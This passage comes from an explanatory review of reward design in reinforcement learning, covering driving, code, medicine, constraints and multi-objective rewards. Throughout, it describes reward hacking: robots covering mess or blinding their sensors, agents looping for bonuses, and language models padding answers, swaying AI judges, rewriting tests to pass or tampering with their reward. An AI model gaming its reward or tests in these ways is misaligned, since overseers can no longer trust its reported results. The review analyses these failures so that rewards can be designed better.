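| Noise correction | An estimate of the reward without sensor errors | Pole balancing, Atari games | Higher reward when signals were noisy | Needs an accurate picture of the noise |
| Exploration bonuses | Extra reward for rare or surprising states | Simulated control tasks with sparse rewards | Reached goals that other agents never reached | Sensitive to how the program represents states |
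| Potential-based shaping | Extra reward for progress, set by a formula | Atari games, a simulated taxi | Faster learning with good hints | Needs expert knowledge; bad hints slow learning |
| Difference rewards | Each agent's contribution to the group's result | Drivers choosing routes | Shorter travel times | Needs knowledge of the whole system |
| Learned weights | A weight that turns extra rewards up or down | Pole balancing, simulated robots | Used helpful extra rewards and suppressed harmful ones | May fall short of the best methods on simulated robots |
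| Human preferences | A reward model learned from people's choices | Simulated robot arms | Better results from limited feedback | Depends on the quality of the feedback |
| Rewards written by language models | Reward code generated from a task description | Simulated and real robots | Beat manually designed rewards | Struggles with very complex tasks |
| Inverse reward design | An inference about the objective behind the written reward | Simulated robots near lava | Avoided dangerous areas | Heavy computation; simplified assumptions |

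Most of these methods help an agent learn from a reward that the designer already trusts. Exploration bonuses, for example, make success easier to find without changing what counts as success. One version converts each state into a short code, so that similar states share a code, then counts how often each code has come up and gives a bonus for the rare ones. In four simulated tasks with sparse rewards, agents with this bonus reached the goal in all four, while agents without a bonus never reached it. The review does not mention the risk that an agent will pursue the bonus instead of the goal. The agent that stopped to watch animated water in Pokémon Red was collecting a similar bonus.

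Difference rewards do change what the agent pursues. Suppose a driver can take a shortcut in 20 minutes or a longer road in 25, and taking the shortcut delays ten other drivers by a minute each. A driver rewarded only for a quick trip takes the shortcut. A difference reward compares all drivers' total travel time with and without this driver. The shortcut adds 30 minutes to the total and the longer road adds 25, so the driver takes the longer road. In the road-network study, agents with difference rewards achieved shorter travel times than agents rewarded only for their own trips, though Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in other settings.

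The method that learns weights uses two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy on the original reward plus the weighted extra rewards, and the outer search adjusts the weights to maximize the original reward that the policy earns. This protects the designer against bad extra rewards but not against a wrong original reward, because the outer search evaluates policies by that reward.

### Applications

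Some researchers tested their methods on physical robots. One group combined learning with an older method of predicting collisions and used a reward that balanced avoiding collisions against travel time. In simulation, their robots succeeded more often and arrived sooner than robots using rival methods. The group then ran the policy on up to eight small wheeled robots, which started around a circle and each had to cross to the opposite side. In another study, of industrial robots working beside people, agents that combined task rewards with internally generated ones learned to avoid collisions better than agents with manually designed rewards. In a third, household robots received advice during training from people or from other trained agents. They completed tasks faster with either kind of advice than without it, and human advice was slightly better in some cases.

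There is less evidence on driving. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a system that learned faster and had fewer collisions in simulated traffic, but it did so by replaying the agent's successful experiences more often, without changing the reward. They suggest that reward shaping could further improve such systems and reduce congestion. The congestion studies they cite used quantum annealing rather than reward shaping, so the effect of reward shaping on congestion is still untested.

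In the study of power-grid defence, the reward goes to a simulated attacker that targets transmission lines. The attacker receives a large reward for causing more than a set number of immediate outages, a smaller one for causing exactly that number, and partial credit for causing fewer. The researchers then use the most damaging attacks to work out the best defences. An attacker that finds an unexpected weakness is useful here, as long as the real grid shares that weakness.

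The review also covers moving policies from simulation to real robots. Designers can randomly vary the simulator's physics and appearance, translate simulated and real observations into a common form, or train simulated and real robots in parallel. In one parallel-training experiment, a real robot that picked up objects by suction benefited when more simulated robots trained alongside it. These methods mostly change the training environment or the data, so they offer little guidance on how to design a reward.

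The only worked example of reward hacking also appears here, a hypothetical cleaning robot rewarded for keeping its surroundings free of mess. The robot might switch off its vision so that it detects no mess, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they can't point out new kinds of mess. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effective reward shaping is crucial to preventing such behaviour, but they cite no experiment in which reward shaping prevented it. Extra rewards for progress would not obviously help with a robot that has disabled the camera its reward depends on. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, that robot is tampering with the input to its reward function, and securing the camera would be a more direct remedy.

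### What the evidence supports

The review suggests that extra rewards often speed up learning, mainly in simulators, when the designer knows the task well enough to choose them.

The surveyed studies provide much less evidence about whether agents learn the right behaviour. Many of them evaluate a method by how much reward the agent collects. That measure can't reveal hacking, because an agent that exploits a loophole, as the circling boat did, also collects more reward. Collision rates, travel times and task success are better evidence, and some of the robot and traffic studies report them.

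The size of the gains is also unclear. The studies used different tasks, algorithms and baselines, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not pool the results. They describe most gains in words such as "significantly", so a reader can't tell how much training time a typical method saves. One of the few figures comes from a study of a two-link pendulum, in which the agent averaged 95% accuracy even when some physical properties were uncertain by 200–300%.

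Ibrahim and colleagues give general practical advice, such as testing the reward repeatedly and choosing a method that suits the domain. For teams of agents, they suggest one technique when theoretical guarantees matter most and another when performance matters most and expert knowledge is available. Readers should check the original papers before using the mathematics, because the review prints two formulas for potential-based shaping and only one is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

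### Combining conflicting aims

Surveys of single fields give more detail about what goes wrong inside a reward. In driving, for example, a car has to be safe, make progress, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law, often all at once. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the parts of published driving rewards into these four groups and identifies problems in each.

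The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so a low-speed bump receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed at impact. If v is in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 67 times the penalty for a crash at 1 m/s. Neither version penalises a near miss. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a second term that grows as the time to a likely collision shrinks.

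Reward terms for progress often measure speed or distance travelled, so they reward the car even when it drives away from its destination. Measuring the straight-line distance to the destination only partly fixes this, because roads bend. Distance along the planned route works better. Nine of the reviewed papers leave out comfort. Two others penalise hard braking, which a car sometimes needs to avoid a crash.

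Combining the terms causes more trouble. Thirteen of the papers add them up. Each term's influence then depends on its size, although Abouelazm and colleagues object that adding them gives safety and progress equal weight. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for each second of delay, the designer has made a collision equivalent to 100 seconds of delay, perhaps without noticing. The review cites an audit by Knox and colleagues in which a car blocked by an obstacle may crash into it because waiting brings a larger penalty.

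Explicit weights make these trade-offs visible, and nine papers set them by hand. But Abouelazm and colleagues found no clear guidance on choosing them, and the right weights may differ between a motorway and a city street. None of the rewards they reviewed adjusted to the driving context. Many included terms for one manoeuvre, such as merging, that would not carry over to others. Zhu and Zhao (2021) had earlier found, in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, that designers relied on trial and error with little theory, and that small design changes could produce substantially different driving.

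One response is to rank the aims. Under a strict ranking, the agent considers comfort only once it has met a set standard on more important aims such as safety. This removes the weights, but someone still has to choose the standards, and no two aims can rank equally. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer *rulebooks*, which rank rules without such standards and have worked in the planning software of self-driving cars. They also suggest *reward machines*, which switch between rewards as the situation changes. Both are proposals for future driving rewards, and the review reports no results from agents trained on them.

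Software has the same problem, and Masud and colleagues offer a more specific remedy. In their survey of more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025, most systems that combine several reward signals add them with fixed weights. For example, a program might earn 1 for passing its tests, plus twice its similarity to a known solution, measured from 0 to 1.

| Program | Tests | Similarity | Fixed sum | Similarity counts only if tests pass |
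|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right but fails | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Looks unusual but works | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fixed sum gives the broken program the higher reward. Masud and colleagues recommend treating correctness as a condition that other signals cannot outweigh, as in the last column. A system called Posterior-GRPO does this by rewarding good reasoning only when the resulting code works.

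This solution brings back the problem that similarity rewards were meant to solve, since an agent whose early attempts all fail has nothing to learn from. Masud and colleagues seem undecided. They cite PPO-Coder, which uses a fixed sum, both as a good example of similarity in a supporting role and as an example of a fragile design. In the table's example, giving similarity a weight below 1 would let a failing program earn partial credit without ever outscoring a working one.

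In medicine, reward designers face delayed effects as well as conflicting aims. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (2021) lists survival, side effects and quality of life among the goals of cancer treatment, and notes that a change of dose may take a long time to show its effect. It warns that an oversimplified reward can lead an agent to do more harm than good. A 2023 review of geriatric medicine, *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms*, adds that the right reward value for a change in a patient's condition is not always obvious, though it influences which treatment the agent chooses. Aims also conflict in heating and ventilation control, though the problem is milder. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* lists air quality, energy use and energy cost as typical aims, and a controller can cut energy use most easily by letting the rooms get cold.

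### Choosing where the reward comes from

Most driving rewards are formulas written by hand, but designers can often choose among several sources of reward. Masud and colleagues sort the options for software into three families: automatic checks, such as running tests or measuring how much of a program the tests exercise; comparisons of the agent's output with a reference answer; and learned evaluators, such as models trained on human preferences. Automatic checks are still the most common, while preference-based rewards are growing fastest.

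Their four-step guide begins with the most faithful check that the task allows:

1. **Choose the source.** If tests are cheap, use them as the main reward. If they are expensive, use them selectively, with cheaper signals to pick out promising candidates. If no tests exist, use the closest available proxy and check that it tracks real success.
2. **Combine signals without sacrificing correctness.** Add other rewards only where they help, and don't let them compensate for failed tests.
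3. **Give feedback at the finest level that is reliable.** If only the finished program can be tested, reward the finished program. If individual steps can be verified, reward the steps.
4. **Match the evaluation to the reward.** Choose benchmarks and measures that suit the kind of reward used in training.

Reliable checks on single steps do not remove the risk Marklund and colleagues identified, because an agent may keep repeating a rewarded step without finishing the job.

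*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It distinguishes rewards that come from people from those generated by AI, and rewards for the task itself from internal ones that encourage exploration. It also describes how a reward can be learned from demonstrations, goals or preferences, and the difficulty with each. Demonstrations show what an expert did but not why, because many rewards could explain the same behaviour. A goal is easy to state, but a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise gives the agent little guidance before it gets there. Designers often reward closeness to the goal instead, which again introduces a proxy. Preferences between two attempts are easier to collect, but turning them into a reward requires a theory of how people choose, and the most widely used theory may not match their actual choices.

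Yu and colleagues mention reward hacking only briefly, as a danger of badly written manual rewards. This is misleading because learned rewards can also be hacked, as when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

### Testing whether a reward is any good

Yu and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate a reward model. The most common is to train an agent on it and measure how well the agent performs. Performance also depends on the learning algorithm and on luck, so a good reward model can look bad if the algorithm fails.

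A second approach measures how far the reward model is from the true reward. Two rewards can differ everywhere and still favour the same behaviour, so a measure called EPIC removes such differences before calculating how closely the rewards correlate. The result puts an upper limit on how much worse an agent could do by following the reward model instead of the true reward. This approach doesn't require training an agent, but it does require the true reward, which nobody has written down for the tasks where designers most need a test.

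The third approach is to convert the reward into an equivalent but simpler form that people can inspect. This can expose obvious mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a loophole such as the lagoon in the boat race, which depended on the game's layout.

Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. The closest was an audit by Knox and colleagues with eight manual checks. Abouelazm and colleagues consider some of these checks impractical for complex driving tasks and suggest starting from software that automatically generates dangerous traffic situations.

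Masud and colleagues complain that software papers usually report how well the trained system performs but offer little evidence about the reward itself. They propose a reporting standard under which researchers would state which signal represents real success, show how much the results depend on the weights, and test what each part of the reward contributes. Where both a proxy and a more faithful measure exist, researchers would report how well the two agree and check whether they diverge during training. This check would detect the rise and fall described in the previous section. The fourth step of the guide is weaker on this point because, for search and ranking tasks, it accepts the same score as both the training reward and the final measure. An agent that exploited the score would then pass its own evaluation.

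Trial and error on patients is rarely acceptable in medicine. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020) found that reinforcement learning consistently outperformed physicians in simulated studies. But every application it covered used records of past patients, and the paper calls for trials in real clinical settings. No patient in such records received the agent's full treatment plan, so researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared under it. A favorable estimate could come from a good policy, a poor reward or a gap in the data.

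### Reward hacking in language models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a survey centred on reward hacking. Its *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* starts from the fact that a goal such as a truthful, helpful and safe answer has many aspects, while a reward is usually a single score. Reducing those aspects to one score loses information, so different answers can receive the same score. For example, a flawed grader may score a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

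The hypothesis combines this compression with two other factors. First, training optimizes strongly for high scores and favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. Second, the model and its grader adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, which can preserve their shared blind spots.

Wang and colleagues then sort reward hacking into four levels, according to what the model exploits.

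| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to raise the score | Padding an answer because graders prefer long ones |
| Representation | Different processes that look the same to the grader | Guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the grader itself | Wording an answer to sway an AI judge |
| Environment | The tools and data that the grader relies on | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |

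The levels are useful because they call for different fixes. A designer can correct for length when scoring answers, but has to restrict access to files to stop a model from rewriting its tests. Wang and colleagues also present the levels as an escalation that comes with greater capability and stronger training. They cite experiments by Denison and colleagues, in which training assistants on easier forms of gaming made later and more serious forms more likely. In some cases the assistants then tampered with their reward without any training on that task. This supports the idea that hacking can spread, but it doesn't show that models move through the levels in order, and a coding agent with write access to its tests can start at the fourth.

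The hypothesis helps organise the cases but is weaker as a prediction. It doesn't measure how much a reward leaves out, so a designer can't use it to tell which rewards will fail. Losing information is also sometimes harmless, as it was when the cleaning robot's proxy ignored the kitchen and the robot could not act at random. Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising through such a bottleneck. Karwowski and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall in only about a fifth of their experiments. Wang and colleagues also try to explain why hacking gets worse as models improve, but Zhao and colleagues found that more capable coding agents had a smaller gap between their results on visible and hidden tests.

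Wang and colleagues also use terms broadly. They list goal misgeneralization among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, although the CoinRun experiment showed that the two need different remedies.

### Agreements, disagreements and gaps

The surveys agree that frequent, detailed rewards make learning easier but give the agent more to exploit, and that combining scores into a single total can hide choices between competing aims. Ibrahim and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both discuss keeping several scores separate, but the agent must eventually pick one action, so this only postpones the choice. Masud and colleagues found no software system that searched for the best available trade-offs between separate aims.

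The surveys disagree most about reward shaping. Ibrahim and colleagues present it as a way to prevent reward hacking, while Masud and colleagues treat extra rewards as a possible cause of failure that should remain secondary to a faithful test. The second view fits the experimental evidence better, including the three-state example in which a small reward for an intermediate step produced the worst possible result. The surveys also disagree about the limits of better rewards. Yu and colleagues hope for reward models that could score many kinds of behaviour. Wang and colleagues' account implies that any such model would still be a proxy, and that strong enough training would push an agent towards behaviour that exploits its errors.

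None of the surveys was designed to measure how often reward hacking occurs in working systems, or to compare design practices on the same tasks using an independent measure of success. Wang and colleagues come closest, with a table that lists the access and computing effort required by 13 kinds of detection method, but not their detection rates. The surveys of driving and software don't report how much of an engineer's time it takes to design and check a reward, which often determines whether anyone does it. Estimates of how much a practice helps therefore have to come from individual experiments and audits, most of which test one practice at a time.

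## Writing down what the agent should achieve

In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that reward design has no established best practices yet, but sketches a procedure. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them in a formula, adjusts the formula until it ranks outcomes as people would, and evaluates the result. At any step, the designer may need to return to an earlier one.

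### From stakeholders to measurements

The list of outcomes depends on whose interests count. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) lists passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents as stakeholders. The weight each group deserves may vary by region, so a reward may suit one city but not another.

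People often describe what they want in terms of how to get it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) suggests asking why each thing they list matters, and repeating the question until the answers are basic enough. For example, someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and roadworks really wants a quick journey, and someone who wants it to avoid tolls wants a cheap one.

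Each aim then needs a measurement. If none exists, Shi and Knox recommend splitting the aim into narrower ones. If the measurement isn't available during training, they suggest measuring something that causes the outcome. If an agent could game the measurement, they suggest using several, so that gaming them all would require roughly the right behaviour. Using several works only if they have different weaknesses. Their example for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Both would detect a car hitting a wall, but they could both miss a heavy car hitting a pedestrian, because the car may hardly slow down.

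Even progress towards a destination is hard to measure. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding the share of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. A car that always stops halfway would average 0.5, the same as a car that completes half its trips and declines to start the others, though most commuters would much prefer the second car. Legal compliance is no easier to measure, because penalties come in different units, including fines, hours in court and time in prison.

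The agent receives its reward step by step, so Knox recommends measurements whose values at each step add up to the total for the run. For example, if the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the return is the negative of the journey time. Before training, the designer should also check the list of outcomes for omissions and overlaps.

### Discounting, time steps and endings

Driving software often acts ten times a second. Knox calculates that at this rate, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward loses 90% of its value in 23 seconds. A crash one minute away counts for about 0.2% of its penalty. If an engineer makes the software act twenty times a second without changing the discount factor, a reward loses 90% of its value in 11.5 seconds. Keeping that time at 23 seconds would require a discount factor of about 0.995.

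Knox advises against discounting in any task that has a natural end, because people don't value outcomes that way and undiscounted returns are easier to read. Learning algorithms often need some discounting to train stably, but designers should still judge the finished policy by its undiscounted return. Without discounting, runs need a guaranteed end, or an agent that circles a reappearing target can collect an unlimited return.

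The conditions that end a run also affect what the agent learns. Suppose a car gets −1 per step until it reaches its destination, 30 steps away, and a crash also ends the run. Driving there earns −30 in total, while crashing on the next step earns −1, so crashing is the better choice unless it carries a penalty of more than 29. Adding a constant to every reward can also change which behavior is best. If the designer adds 2 to each step's reward, the car earns +1 per step and does best by never arriving. Knox notes that such a shift is harmless only when all runs last equally long.

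### Rewarding outcomes rather than methods

Two standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig's on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, advise designers to reward the outcome they want rather than the way they think the agent should achieve it. Sutton and Barto add that hints about method belong in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of future reward.

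In a grid world, if the reward is 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, an agent can keep collecting reward by stepping forward and back forever. Adding a penalty of 1 for each step that doesn't approach the goal removes the incentive to do this, but it will penalise the right route if the goal moves or the designer misjudged the route. Penalising every step by 1 until the agent reaches the goal avoids both problems.

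Knox and colleagues found many reward functions in published work on driving that reward how the car drives rather than what it should achieve. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another rewarded staying near the centre of a race track, and its designers acknowledged that this kept the car off the best path.

Genuine outcomes can also interfere with each other, as when a reward for saving fuel discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that fuel has a real cost, so with the right weights the agent gives up safety only when the exchange is worthwhile overall. Staying in lane, however, has no value of its own, so an agent rewarded for it can collect more reward while its driving gets worse.

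The boundary between outcomes and methods is not always clear. To save effort, Shi and Knox let designers measure causes instead of their effects, using a map of which variables influence which. This is safe only if the map is complete. An agent rewarded for avoiding the known causes of accidents may still cause accidents in a way missing from the map.

Breaking the rule is easiest to justify when success is rare and the bonus is too small to outweigh success. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives agents that search for information a score from 0 to 1 for their answer and up to 0.25 more for retrieving useful evidence, so a fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one. But a partly correct answer can still beat a better one, since an answer worth 0.6 with the full bonus scores 0.85, more than an answer worth 0.8 with no bonus.

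Sometimes people also care about how the agent achieves its goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that trade electricity for households. Bluffing might lower a household's bill, but other people in the market would find it unacceptable, so honest trading is one of the outcomes that the reward should cover.

### What a weighted sum allows

Most designers combine their measurements into a weighted sum. For example, a warehouse robot might receive a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and a penalty each time it enters an area reserved for people.

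| Plan for one shift | Parcels | Entries | Return with a penalty of 10 | Return with a penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Cut through once | 55 | 1 | 45 | 35 |
| Cut through three times | 105 | 3 | 75 | 45 |

With a penalty of 10, the agent gains more reward from the extra parcels than it loses for the violations. Doubling the penalty to 20 makes a single entry a net loss, but three entries still earn more reward than staying out. A penalty of 22 would be enough here, until a faster robot or a busier day made the shortcut more valuable. A penalty weight can prevent violations only if the designer knows the most an agent could gain from one.

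Weighted sums can also rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose one cancer treatment scores 10 for controlling the tumour and 0 for preserving quality of life, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the third treatment always scores 4 overall, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the third treatment, even though many patients would prefer it. Choosing between the first two by coin toss gives an average of 5 on each aim, but no single patient gets a balanced result.

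Even so, Knox recommends trying hard to make a weighted sum work, partly because people can read it. Designers can handle some awkward cases by changing what they measure, such as by counting only trips that arrive without a collision. To set the weights, Shi and Knox propose repeatedly asking a person which of two imaginary runs they prefer. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the method picks questions that divide the remaining ones roughly in half. Their paper covers the theory, which assumes that some set of weights fits the person's preferences.

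### Pricing outcomes in money

Another way to avoid arbitrary weights is to express every outcome in the same unit, and Knox and colleagues suggest money. The return for a trip would then be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, with non-financial outcomes priced based on what people would pay for them.

Governments already price small risks of death this way. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the price of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. If passengers value their time at $30 an hour, a car should accept that extra risk only if doing so saves more than about 23 minutes.

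Many outcomes have no such price. Knox and colleagues give the examples of time spent in prison and the costs an offence imposes on police and courts. A designer can also count the same cost twice, for example by including repairs under both collisions and maintenance. And willingness to pay depends on income, so a careless designer could put a lower price on danger in poor districts. Even a full set of prices may not settle a dispute, as in the insulin simulation by Pan and colleagues.

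A reward measured in money is still a weighted sum, so enough profit outweighs any violation. But using money lets people see and challenge how much profit offsets a given violation. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained on such a reward.

### Separate scores and priority orderings

A *vector reward* has a separate score for each aim, such as parcels and entries. The algorithm can learn several policies, each suited to a different trade-off, and people can choose among them later. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which people select a policy, review what it does, and then change the selection or add an aim they had missed. If the warehouse's managers became more worried about entries, they could switch policies without training a new one.

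*LEMUR* (2026) applies this approach to aims that nobody has written as a formula. It learns a separate reward model for each aim from people's preferences. Agents can hack these models like any other reward model, and someone still has to choose the final trade-off.

A *priority ordering* settles the trade-off in advance by ranking the aims. In its strict form, called *lexicographic*, the agent compares plans on the most important aim and considers the next aim only to break ties. The warehouse robot would stay out of the reserved area no matter how many more parcels it could deliver by entering. But it would also give up every delivery to reduce its chance of entering from one in a billion to zero, so practical versions usually set an acceptable level for each aim.

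The rulebooks that Abouelazm and colleagues recommend for driving are more flexible. A rulebook is a set of rules and a graph showing which rules outrank which, and designers can learn some or all of the ranking from data. Planning software then searches for the action with the least serious rule violations. A car could cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist without anyone having to assign numerical weights to the two rules.

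It is easy to make mistakes when turning a ranking into a training reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a language model that proposes scientific ideas, which a grader checks against five primary and four secondary yes-or-no criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. If each "yes" counts as 1, an idea that meets every primary criterion earns 5, while an idea that meets only three primary criteria but all four secondary ones earns 7. This reverses the intended priority. Awarding 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would preserve it, because all four secondary criteria together would earn less than a single primary one.

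### Reward machines

Some goals depend on what has already happened. Suppose a robot has to visit a depot before going to a customer, but the state records only its current position. The robot would get the reward for reaching the customer whether or not it had been to the depot. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current state and action is adequate. It also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

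Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, propose *reward machines*, which can solve this problem by adding a simple memory. A reward machine has several modes, a reward for each, and rules for switching between them. The delivery robot would start in "fetch" mode, switch to "deliver" mode at the depot, and get a reward for reaching the customer only in "deliver" mode. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a related approach, in which the designer states the task as a logical formula instead of writing a reward by hand.

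A driving reward could have separate modes for motorways and city streets. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that designers would need a mechanism for switching between modes and might divide the task too finely. An agent that can influence the switch may also learn to stay in whichever mode gives the most reward.

### Constraints and the Lagrange multiplier

*Constrained reinforcement learning* separates what the agent should maximise from what it must limit. The designer writes a reward and a cost, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost:

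maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

For the warehouse robot, J_reward is the expected number of parcels per shift and J_cost is the expected number of entries. A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price λ (lambda), called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent maximises

J_reward(π) − λ × (J_cost(π) − d)

After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price, where η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment:

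new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (J_cost(π) − d)

The penalty weight λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. Suppose d is 0.1 entries per shift, η is 10 and λ starts at 10, and the robot finds the best of its three plans in every round. In the first round it cuts through three times, which raises λ to 39. It then stays out, and λ falls by 1 per round until it reaches 21, when cutting through becomes the best plan again. Three more entries raise λ to 50, and the cycle repeats every 30 rounds. With three entries per cycle, the robot averages exactly 0.1 per round. If the designer sets d to 0, the first violation raises λ to 40, where it stays, and the robot never enters again.

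With a constraint, the designer can state a limit in natural units instead of guessing a penalty weight. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this makes some requirements more direct and intuitive to specify. But the limit applies to an average, so it can permit occasional serious violations, and the agent may break it repeatedly while λ is still adjusting. It is safer to block actions outright if they must never happen. A constraint also covers only the quantity being measured, so a robot that learned to avoid the entry sensor would satisfy it.

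### A constraint in a cleaning grid world

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) tested a simple version of this idea. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the robot can score by covering dirt as well as by removing it. The true reward counts only the units that reach the bin.

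Osei first confirmed the gap between the sensor score and the amount delivered by running two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while the one that did not averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor score for 500 runs, all on one layout, and it learned to cover dirt. In its final test it scored 23, covered two squares and delivered nothing.

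The constrained agent received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and again if it finished a run still carrying some. It also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two units. Osei writes that this agent abandoned no dirt, yet the penalty recorded for its final run shows that it picked up one unit and never delivered it. The baseline's figures don't quite agree either, because a sensor reading of 23 implies that it cleared or covered three squares, and the accounting lists two.

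The penalty was probably not the only cause of the improvement. The constrained agent trained for 800 runs, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the baseline. The penalty stayed fixed at 2, so the experiment did not test an adjustable multiplier.

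Osei also proves that, over a run, the rise in the sensor's count equals the units delivered plus the cost. So if the cost is capped at K, the robot must deliver at least the sensor's gain minus K, though a robot that does nothing also satisfies this bound. The study's main limitation is that anyone who can measure this cost can already measure the true objective, because subtracting the cost from the sensor's gain gives the true reward exactly. The constraint worked in a toy environment where the designer knew both ways to cheat and could detect each of them. Such a test can't show whether a constraint would stop an exploit nobody had anticipated, or whether the result would hold even in a different room.

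### Whether a single number is enough

Weighted sums, prices and multipliers all give the agent a single number to maximise. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that maximising such a number can produce intelligence. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and acquired openings, tactics and endgame skills that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The paper argues that even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could, in a rich enough world, lead an agent to learn navigation, tool use and persuasion. It also says that one number can represent a weighted combination of several aims, and regards methods built for multiple aims as specialised solutions that usually don't generalise.

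Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, a vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources. They argue that an agent with separate scores could explain which trade-off it had made and ask for help when it met an unfamiliar one.

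The claim about orderings is true for quantities that vary continuously, but not for every ranking. On the nine-item checklist, with weights of 5 and 1, the secondary criteria can't outweigh a primary one, however many are met. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which a single reward can express a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises two of them: people must be able to compare any two outcomes, and no aim can be so important that nothing makes up for losing some of it. A single reward can't fully express a goal that fails either condition.

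The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain where abilities come from, and they expect many different rewards to produce them. This is little help to a designer who wants a particular result, because an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will still collect pebbles, however intelligent it becomes. Vamplew and colleagues are closer to the designer's problem, but they support their case for safety with argument more than experiment, and they accept that separate scores would not guarantee control over a superhuman agent. Separate scores also don't help with an outcome that nobody listed, such as the wet paint in the delivery robot's path.

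## Adding guidance that speeds learning

A reward can accurately represent the objective and still be too rare to learn from. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses a test task in which an agent has to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner. In one version, the only reward is at the far corner, at least 48 moves away, so the agent earns nothing until it gets there by chance.

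To speed learning, designers add small extra rewards for signs of progress. The agent maximises its total reward, so if it can keep collecting these extra rewards without finishing the task, it learns to do that instead.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward whenever it was heading towards the target and received no penalty for the rest of the lap.

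*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. Each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 as a hint. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the pair, as in the earlier grid-world example. Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes this. A move forward and a move back then total -2, the same as without hints.

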